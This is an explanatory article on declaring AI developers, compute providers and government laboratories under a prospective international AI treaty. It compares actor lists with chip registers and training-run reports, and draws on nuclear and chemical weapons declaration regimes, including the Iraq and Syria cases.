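# Declaring who does large-scale AI work under a treaty: companies, government bodies and individuals

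## What a declaration of AI actors is, and where the idea stands

A declaration of AI actors is a formal statement in which a country names the companies, government agencies and individuals under its authority that do large-scale work on artificial intelligence. The country would submit the statement under an international treaty to limit or monitor advanced AI, and the other members could then check it. Countries already make similar declarations about nuclear material and chemical plants. As of December 2026, no treaty in force requires a country to tell any other country who is doing large-scale AI work.

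An entry in such a declaration would need at least four facts: the actor's name, its legal seat, the kind of work it does and the scale of that work. The legal seat is the country whose law created the body, which for a company is usually the country where it is registered. For a person, the nearest equivalents are nationality and residence. A developer may be registered in one country, employ most of its engineers in a second and rent chips in a third, so a list that gives only the seat could send an inspector to an empty office. The kind of work matters because a firm that trains new models raises different questions from a compute provider, which operates AI chips that other people use (typically a cloud company).

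### Units of scale

A training run is a computation that sets or changes the parameters of an AI model, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in the run. A convenient unit for chip speed is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, or about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

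Simple arithmetic connects the two measures:

time in seconds = FLOP of the run ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. At 40%, a plausible assumption, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 need about three. The number of chips therefore limits what an actor could have trained in a given period, but the actor may have trained less or nothing at all, since the same chips can spend the whole year answering customers' questions.

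Some invented entries for an imaginary State A may make this more concrete:

| Actor | Legal seat | Kind of work | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer | State A, with a parent company in State B | Trains general-purpose models on rented chips | Largest run in the past year: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cloud company | State A | Compute provider; trains nothing itself | 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Defence ministry laboratory | State A | Adapts existing models for military use | 4,000 H100-equivalents |
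| Individual who pays for cloud time personally | Resident of State A, national of State C | Trains models alone | Largest run in the past year: 10²⁴ FLOP |

No single unit works for every row. Counting training FLOP would put the cloud company at zero, although the developer could not have done its training run without a cloud provider.

### Sites, training runs and actors

A treaty can require states to declare sites and chips, training runs, actors, or some mixture of these. Suppose the private developer in the table trains one model in two data centres that belong to the cloud company. A declaration of sites and chips would list two buildings, the number of chips in each and probably the cloud company's name, but it might not mention the developer. A declaration of training runs would list one run, with its dates and its size in FLOP. A declaration of actors would list the developer and,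 if the treaty covers compute providers, the cloud company too.

A training run ends after some weeks or months, and a data centre stays where it is but changes tenants. The developer keeps its staff and methods from one run, and one data centre, to the next, and it still exists in the months when it trains nothing. But a company is harder to track than a large building with a large electricity supply, because it is an entry in a register and its owners can quickly rename or split it.

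Most existing design work concerns chips and training runs. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the FLOP used in training and relies on tracking AI chips to verify compliance.

### Who declares to whom

In an AI treaty with actor declarations, each state party (a state bound by the treaty) would be responsible for the actors under its jurisdiction or control. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over its territory, the companies registered there and its nationals. Control is practical power, such as a government's power over a data centre it runs on a military base abroad. Arms-control treaties often use both terms so that a state cannot avoid a duty by moving the activity somewhere its ordinary law does not reach.

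The pairing creates overlaps. If a developer has its seat in State A and its chips in State B, both states have some jurisdiction over what it does. Both may list it, which is untidy but harmless, or neither may list it because each assumes the other has.

Companies do not normally report directly to an international organisation. They would report to a national authority, the domestic office that collects the information and compiles the state's declaration. The national authority would send the declaration to the treaty body, the international organisation that receives and checks declarations. The treaty body would therefore get its information about a company from that company's own government.

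A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the treaty covers. If State A lists a developer's largest run as 10²⁵ FLOP and the real figure is 10²⁶, its declaration is incorrect. If every entry is accurate but State A has left out a covered laboratory in its defence ministry, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Completeness is much harder to check than accuracy, because an omission, unlike a false entry, leaves the treaty body with no name or number to compare with other evidence. The treaty body also cannot simply rely on what companies have already told their governments. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, describes rules in the EU, the US and China that require developers to document and report on their own systems' capacities, and cautions that such self-reporting does not replace outside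 oversight and verification. The caution is about developers' reports on their systems, but it applies at least as strongly to a government that reports on its own agencies.

### The position in December 2026

Governments made a series of statements about AI risk in the autumn of 2026, and several involve reporting on incidents, models and test results.

On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by political leaders on the most capable AI models. The first copy listed signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent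 evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

None of this provides for a declaration of actors. An incident report would presumably identify a developer, but only after something had gone wrong there. The proposed institution comes closer, because an inspectorate has to know whom to inspect. Its founders might eventually draw up a list, but they are a long way from that. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

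France, which had not joined the September statement, gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency (Élysée) calls the result the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands, whose version includes the signatories, calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK), as did nine companies. The US Treasury Secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the US did not sign.

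The Paris text goes further on disclosure than the autumn's other texts. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository, and to work on common ways to classify and report incidents. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels. But no state has to say which developers it has, and the commitments are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

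In the latest development, a domestic one, US officials met on 3 December with the companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced deadlines, which the White House gives in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published milestones don't include a list of developers for the US or any other government.

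The signatures in Paris and Washington amount to lists of AI companies. Together they include thirteen firms, but no Chinese developer, government laboratory or individual. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, is on the Paris list and Google is not. Companies get onto these lists by choosing to sign, whereas an actor declaration would include them because of the work they do, whether or not they chose to be listed.

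The US and China have a dialogue and an alert channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the Beijing summit of May 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments announced a formal dialogue in late September, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. They use different names (the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "AI"), but both describe the same plan to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed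 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent later said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither government has announced a commitment to name its developers or its military laboratories to the other.

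On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation in AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve US, Chinese and European authors. They draw on past cooperation between the US and China and examine how a broad governance goal can become a concrete claim that the other side can check. They discuss three approaches to checking, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The abstract does not mention a declaration or register of actors.

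An actor declaration would fit their framing, though, because each entry in it is a checkable claim. Checking that a company did no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP involves only that company's computing, while checking that the declaration omits nobody involves all the computing in the country. It is far from obvious that a method good enough for the first check would be good enough for the second.

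The most immediate political obstacle is US opposition to new AI oversight bodies, which would include a treaty body. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would press the other G20 members not to establish such bodies. Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Two governments could still exchange lists of actors without founding an organisation to receive them, but a multilateral version is unlikely while the US policy lasts.

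The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless hopes to secure an international "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. He takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami later in December. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, suggests that he will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and open private talks instead. He would need both the US and China to agree, and few people know what form the pact would take.

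## Deciding whether to list actors as well as data centres and training runs

A list of actors would supplement a treaty's other declarations, so its value depends on how much those already reveal. Two published drafts are a fair guide to what those other declarations might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the US and China lead a coalition that stops work towards AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older and shorter draft with a similar aim, proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than a fixed amount of computation to develop.

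### What the draft treaties would reveal

| Provision | Content of the report | Does it identify the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Each training run above a size threshold, before it starts: code, data and estimated FLOP | Not among the listed items, but hard to avoid |
| MIRI draft, Article V | Each chip cluster above a size threshold: location, chip types, quantity, serial numbers and connections | No |
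| MIRI draft, Article VII | What the chips in a cluster are doing, according to its operator | Only if the operator has to name its customers |
| Miotti, Article II | Anyone the state suspects of developing highly dangerous AI | Yes, as a suspect |
| Miotti, Article V | Amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips | No |

The register of chip clusters in the MIRI draft is the most detailed of these. Each state would submit it within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the coalition's technical body (the draft's version of a treaty body) would have to approve the move. But the listed fields all describe hardware, so an inspector could trace a chip by its serial number without learning whose model it had trained.

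Reports of training runs would identify developers more directly than lists of data centres. Under Article IV, a state would report any run above the monitoring threshold before it started, whether a government agency or a private body was behind it. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The technical body could then monitor the training, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. Somebody would have to explain the code to the inspectors, so the developer could hardly stay anonymous. But the technical body would learn about developers only from individual runs, so it would receive no reports about a developer that did only smaller runs or did no training for a year.

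Article VII covers the everyday use of the chips. It lets the technical body choose from methods including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and declarations by each cluster's operator about its workloads. The technical body could also have some declared workloads rerun to check whether the results match. Depending on the declaration form, a cloud company could describe its workloads customer by customer, or only by type without naming anyone.

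The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft do not include a general list of actors. Article IX comes closest. It gives each state a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers and organisations whose work borders on restricted research, but it does not require the agency to send its list of contacts abroad. The draft also recommends steps for today, and the closest of these to a declaration is for countries with sizable AI capabilities to share the locations of their large data centres. Its hypothetical route to the full agreement begins with transparency and confidence-building measures between the US and China, and an exchange of names would fit well among them.

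In Miotti's draft, the only names that a state must send abroad are those of suspects, which go to the United Nations Security Council. This seems a poor way to build a register. A government has good reason to hesitate before reporting one of its own companies to a body that can impose sanctions, whereas putting a company on a routine list does not accuse it of anything. The draft also requires any entity that develops or uses systems in the band just below the ban to show that it follows safety rules, and requires civilian developers to report evidence of danger. A government could not enforce either duty without its own list of these entities, but it would not have to show the list to anyone.

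The most recent proposal comes from Martin and Kelly (2026), two legal scholars writing in Just Security, an online journal of law and security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that states can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that others can verify and audit. Their emphasis on process makes the developer relevant again, because auditors of a development process need access to an organisation's records and staff, and a register of chips would help little with that.

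### What a list of names would add

Treaties bind states, but companies do most frontier AI work. Companies could sign November's Paris text alongside governments because it was a voluntary statement. Under a treaty, each government would have to impose the duty on companies through its own law. The MIRI draft gives the example of the US, which adopted an implementation act in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that has promised to limit training must therefore know which organisations to restrain.

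This shows that the government needs a list, but not that anyone else should see it. New York State will soon have a list of this kind without a treaty requiring it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large frontier developers must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027. Declaring the list to other parties adds a check on the government itself. If State A leaves out a developer that rents chips in State B, officials in State B may notice. A government that cannot produce a list also gives the other parties reason to doubt its ability to enforce the treaty.

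The number of actors a government needs to list depends on what it regulates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a debate between advocates of rules for AI models and advocates of rules for the uses of AI. Model-based rules concentrate the compliance burden on developers. Use-based rules give developers more freedom to experiment and would presumably apply to hospitals, banks and any other organisation that uses a model. A register of all these users would soon cover nearly the whole economy, so actor declarations make sense mainly for a treaty about developing models.

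A better reason to share names is that a data centre's operator may not be the developer using it, and the MIRI draft could make this more common. It would require states to move small chip clusters into larger monitored facilities if necessary, while the owners kept using their chips remotely. Each facility would then host work by more tenants, but the register has no column for them.

The obvious remedy is to add the main customers' names to the site register. For a developer that rents the same building for years, this would do nearly the same job as a separate list of actors, at much lower cost. It would work less well for short tenancies. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a customer could arrive after one quarterly update and leave before the next. An honest customer would still appear in advance reports of training runs, but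 not under a treaty that adopted only the chip register. The register may also fail to identify the real customer, because the name on the contract may belong to a subsidiary or a reseller, and the operator may neither know nor care who is behind it. An actor declaration starts with the developer, which knows that it is the real customer.

A developer can also spread its work over several sites. The wording of the MIRI draft covers a single run divided between two data centres, because the threshold applies to the whole computation and the definition of a cluster includes chips that are networked to work together. But if a developer carries out ten separate runs at ten sites, each nine-tenths of the size that triggers a report, no report is due and every site looks ordinary, even though the developer has used nine times the threshold in total. Those runs may only produce ten mediocre models,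 but they may also be experiments that teach the developer how to make one very good model. An actor declaration would expose the pattern only if each entry included the actor's total computing over the year, wherever it took place, rather than just a name and address.

A list of sites can miss a company that works across borders. The MIRI draft gives the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third, and it makes each state responsible for the part within its jurisdiction. All three states could declare their sites honestly and still leave the company out, because the third would list the chips, the second has no site to declare, and the first has only an office. Unless the data centre operator in the third state names its customers, the company appears only if its home state has to list it and ask about its work abroad.

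### Someone to question, and something to compare

Inspectors have less physical evidence to work with in a data centre than in a nuclear plant. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and that weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do. Computations leave no physical traces, so a chip that trained a prohibited model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. An inspector who arrives afterwards has to rely on records and people, but a cloud company's on-site technicians may not be able to explain a customer's training code.

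Equipment installed in advance would reduce this dependence. Inspectors could use power and network measurements to detect that something like training took place, and could repeat the declared workload to check whether the operator's account was true. They would still need the original code and data, which normally belong to the developer. A list of developers would therefore help, though perhaps only to a limited extent, because it would identify an organisation without giving inspectors the right to interview its staff or see its files. The treaty would have to grant that right separately, since otherwise the developer could refuse to cooperate.

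An actor list can also be used to check the site list. Suppose State A's site list includes two data centres where a developer trains its models, but the developer's entry in the actor list includes three. Either the developer has made a mistake or the site list is missing a data centre. This check requires each entry to state where the actor does its computing, in addition to its name, seat, kind of work and scale.

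The value of the comparison depends on how independent the two records are. Say the site register misses one data centre in ten, and the developers' entries miss one in five. If the errors are unrelated, both records will miss only one in fifty:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

If the same official removes the same buildings from both lists, the second list may not help at all, and one in ten will still be missing. These figures are invented, but a single national authority would normally compile both lists and could make them agree before submitting either. Comparing them should therefore be a fairly good way to find clerical errors and companies that mislead their own government, but a poor way to find a government that cheats.

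Comparing declarations works better across borders. If a developer's home state lists its foreign data centres and the host states list the sites on their territory, a data centre would go undeclared only if both governments omitted it. Most large developers and cloud companies operate in several countries, so there would be quite a lot to compare. A military laboratory that uses its own chips on its own base would give other states nothing to compare.

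### Separate lists for governments and private actors

The simplest actor declaration would put everyone in one list, but there are reasons to separate government bodies from non-state actors, meaning companies, universities, non-profits and individuals that are not part of a government. The first is attribution, which means legally deciding whose act something is. A state is directly responsible for what its own agencies do. It is not automatically responsible for what a private company does on its territory, although it may be at fault for failing to stop the company.

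The MIRI draft reflects this distinction in Article IV, where each state promises not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. If a defence laboratory exceeds the limit, the state has plainly broken the first promise. If a company does so in secret, the dispute will be about what the government knew and whether it tried hard enough to prevent the run. The other parties would want to know which case they were dealing with. Separate lists would commit the state to an answer before it had a reason to describe a government laboratory as a private business.

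Many organisations would not fit neatly on either a private or a government list. A government may own a company outright, or hold a minority share and appoint half the board. A private contractor may run a national laboratory with public money. Sorting actors by legal form would put the contractor on the private list, while sorting them by control would probably put it on the government list. Control is the better test because legal form is easy to change, but control is harder to prove. At a minimum, the treaty should require every covered actor to appear on one of the lists, or the contractor could end up on neither.

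Governments also have more legal power over their own agencies than over companies. A government can instruct its agencies directly, but it usually needs a statute to compel a company, and the constitution may limit what the statute can do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines these limits in the US and concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights (its parameters). It also describes the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint (a government order that blocks speech before it happens). The paper deals with restrictions on research, and a duty to report is milder. Still, a government could easily find that it can promise fuller entries for its own laboratories than for private ones, and using a single form for both would lower every entry to the standard set for private laboratories.

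A government's existing records may not cover both companies and government bodies. New York's register applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reports. That test makes some sense for businesses, but a defence laboratory has no revenue. A state that copied a register like this into its treaty declaration would therefore omit its own laboratories, even if every entry were accurate.

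Secrecy is the only one of these reasons that really calls for separate documents. A column marked "government" or "private" would deal with attribution, and a form with optional fields could deal with different legal powers. But a company worries mainly that competitors will learn its trade secrets, while a defence ministry worries about foreign governments, which are the readers of a treaty declaration. Two documents would let the treaty body restrict access to one without hiding the whole list. The drawback is that governments will also use the restricted document for anything they would rather not discuss. For example, a ministry could hide a company's work by giving the company a defence contract and moving its entry to the restricted document.

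### The case for counting chips instead

The argument against listing actors is that chips are much easier to count than organisations, so a list of actors adds paperwork and very little assurance. The claim about counting is hard to dispute. The MIRI draft points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A treaty body could start counting chips at a few factories, but it would have no similar place to start counting organisations.

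Large groups of installed chips are also hard to hide. According to the MIRI draft, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are difficult to conceal because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. If the treaty body knew about every large cluster and could verify what each one was doing, nobody could carry out a prohibited large run, and a list of actors would only be a convenience for inspectors.

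The names at the top of the list would already be familiar. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* attributes most frontier training runs to three American laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and gives a comparable Chinese set of six (Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu). Declaring these would tell the other side nothing new. The useful entries would be the unfamiliar ones, such as a military laboratory or a small company that rents a great deal of computing, but those take the most work to find and check. The critics are right that a short list would be easy to compile but uninformative, and that a long one could become expensive.

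Their argument depends on a nearly complete chip register, which the MIRI draft acknowledges would be difficult to achieve. It says it is uncertain whether states could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. It also argues that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the existing stock is dangerous in absolute terms even if it becomes a small share of the total. An actor list could help to fill such gaps, since an organisation known to train models but with no declared chips would be an obvious one to question first.

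The critics must also assume that someone can verify how the chips are used, which is less certain than counting them. The MIRI draft warns that existing technology for remote monitoring probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit, and would keep inspectors on site or the chips switched off until better methods exist. If a treaty adopted the register but not the inspectors, its parties would know where the chips were but very little about their use. Developers' declarations would be only weak evidence of use, but the parties would still know more with them than with the register alone.

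Most importantly, listing only data centres and training runs is enough only if the dangerous work needs a lot of chips. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If that continued, and training took the same length of time, a model that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 120 in four years and 14 in six. A cluster of 14 chips is too small for the draft to require its registration. The trend may not last that long, and the draft would restrict the research behind it because of this problem. The draft also mentions ways of building AI that might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Counting specialised chips would reveal almost nothing about them.

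An actor list may miss the same groups as the chip register if the state finds its actors through chip purchases and cloud bills, because a group that uses few chips will be missing from those records too.

An actor list is more promising for organisations that are already on it. A developer that has trained large models for years and then switches to methods that need few chips would gradually disappear from the chip register, but it would stay on an actor list if the treaty did not let actors leave as soon as their computing fell. Neither record helps much with small, unknown groups, and the MIRI draft relies instead on monitoring individual researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

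An actor list would add least to a treaty with a reliable chip register and inspectors in every large data centre. It would add more to an early, weaker agreement between governments that refuse to admit inspectors, because exchanging names doesn't require access to any site. But those governments would also be least able to notice a missing name.

To limit paperwork, negotiators could put the developer's name in each training-run report and the main customers' names in the chip register. The separate list of actors could then be short, giving each actor's parent company, its total computing for the year and whether a government controls it. The list would also keep the names of developers that are between training runs.

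## Learning from nuclear, chemical and biological declarations

Governments are expected to declare dangerous work in their own countries under nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, but some have hidden large weapons programmes. Iraq hid nuclear work, Syria hid chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union hid a biological programme inside an apparently civilian organisation. These failures are more useful to the designers of an AI treaty than the many honest declarations, because the main doubt about a list of AI actors is whether anyone would notice if one were missing.

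### Iraq and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states are not using them to make weapons. Its original system concentrated on material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) must declare its uranium and plutonium to the agency, whose inspectors then do something close to a stocktake:

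missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the result of the calculation is larger than measurement error can explain, somebody may have taken material for a weapon. But the calculation includes only what the state has entered in its books, so a second store of uranium in an undeclared building would not change the result.

Iraq took advantage of this. It joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium in buildings that the inspectors never entered, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. Their main method used magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms, which a bomb needs, from the heavier ones. The US had used this method during the Second World War and then largely given it up, so few people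 expected to find it in Iraq. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers to search.

Iraq's declaration of its nuclear material had been largely correct but badly incomplete. To judge completeness, the IAEA needed to ask states about more than material and to visit more places. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) begins its history of these reforms in 1991. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, according to an IAEA account. A committee drafted a model text to improve the detection of undeclared activities. According to an IAEA progress report, the agency's members urged the committee to hurry in September 1996. The agency's board approved the Model Additional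 Protocol in May 1997.

### Two duties for nuclear research

A state that chooses to add the Protocol to its existing agreement must submit a much fuller declaration. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provides a standard format. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American analysis of the Protocol, lists the main subjects: uranium and thorium ores, factories that make enrichment equipment, research, and trade in nuclear equipment. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force. Most updates are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year.

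The entries most relevant to AI concern research that uses no nuclear material, such as spinning an empty centrifuge to test its bearings. A stocktake can't detect that work because there is no stock. The state's duty to report it depends on who is behind it, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains:

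| | Article 2.a.(i) | Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Anything "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state | Research with none of these links to the state |
| Duty | Provide the information | "Make every reasonable effort" to provide it |
| Subjects | Most of the fuel cycle, including conversion, enrichment, reactors, fuel fabrication and reprocessing | Enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain dangerous waste |
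| Place | Anywhere in the world | The state's own territory |

The difference between the duties probably reflects what a government can be expected to know. It knows which laboratories it pays, but a private team that tests centrifuge parts without touching uranium may not need a licence, so officials may have no reason to know about it. A state that firmly promised to declare every such team could break the treaty just because it hadn't heard of one. Under the softer duty, failing to declare a private laboratory is a breach only if the state did not try hard enough to find it. The shorter list of subjects also makes sense, because enrichment and reprocessing are the steps that produce material for a bomb, and an unknown private laboratory would matter most there.

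However, this flexibility lets a government blame any omission on limited knowledge. To prove a breach of the softer duty, the other parties would have to find the laboratory and also show what the government's officials did or failed to do.

Even for government research, the Protocol requires only a general description and a location, not a list of organisations, although an address will usually identify one. If the IAEA suspects that a building outside a declared nuclear site is connected to work on the site, it can ask who is carrying out the activity there. The state must then make every reasonable effort to identify the person or entity. An AI treaty could usefully copy this right, because it covers buildings the state had not thought to mention.

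The nuclear-weapon states have narrower duties. In the UK government's version, the firm duty covers only research done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or otherwise relevant to one, so the UK need not declare research it conducts purely for its own purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for the time being, so their declarations mainly help the IAEA understand what other countries are doing. An AI treaty with the same exemption for its leading powers would leave out the government laboratories that the other parties most want to know about.

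### Chemical companies on the form

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes much closer to producing a list of companies. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics, inks and medicines, so banning the ingredients would have closed a good part of the chemical industry. Article VI instead lets companies keep using them, subject to declarations and inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the treaty.

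Companies report through their national authorities. For a plant site that handles Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, the entry includes the site's name and address and the name of its owner or operating company. The Convention's Annex on Chemicals sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how little other use they have, and the Verification Annex sets lower thresholds for the more dangerous ones. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but have significant legitimate uses and that industry produces in large commercial quantities, according to a background paper hosted by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

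| Chemicals | Example | Amount in a year above which a site is declarable |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams at a laboratory for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals |
| Schedule 2, most dangerous entry | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne |
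| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes at a plant making one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

States must declare the few other facilities allowed to make Schedule 1 chemicals, such as a laboratory that tests gas masks, whatever amount they make. For Schedule 2, the threshold applies to making, processing or consuming the chemical. For Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals, it applies only to making them, so a factory that buys phosgene does not have to be declared for it. Together, states declare several thousand industrial sites, most of them in the bottom row.

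States declare both their past activities and their plans to the OPCW. Reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and states report their plans before the year starts. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks the declarations for those two years and the plans for 2026. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) covers the plans for Schedule 1 facilities. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, British officials sent the OPCW the industrial report on 2024 on 18 March 2025, a report on the country's defences against chemical weapons on 4 April, and the plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 on 20 August.

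Some smaller rules would suit AI developers well. A state must still declare a site that exceeded a Schedule 2 threshold in any of the previous three years, even if the site no longer does. If a company plans extra Schedule 2 or 3 work after the annual declaration, the state must report it at least five days before the work begins. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the state reports production in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so the OPCW learns roughly how large a plant is without competitors learning its exact output. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, the threshold for routine inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration, so the OPCW learns about many more plants than it has to visit.

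The declaration system relies on companies that want to stay in business and don't want to be caught breaking the law. It is a good way to find out who makes phosgene for plastics, but it won't reveal a government that makes sarin for its own army, because that government would have to report itself.

### Syria's long correction

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 to avert threatened airstrikes after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014, and they have since been destroyed. OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), says inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

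From 2014, an OPCW team opened 26 issues about gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration repeatedly in response, but by May 2026 the OPCW had closed only seven of the issues. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

Assad's officials repeatedly stalled the OPCW. In 2021 the OPCW proposed talks for May, and Syria replied in August, offering October instead. Syria then refused a visa to a team member who had visited several times over the previous seven years, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). More than a year later, the OPCW was still trying to arrange the 25th round of consultations, and Syria had not supplied documents that inspectors had been requesting since 2019, according to Global Issues'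 *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022).

The formal penalties did little to speed up Syria's declaration. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, name the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended several of Syria's rights. The declaration remained incomplete.

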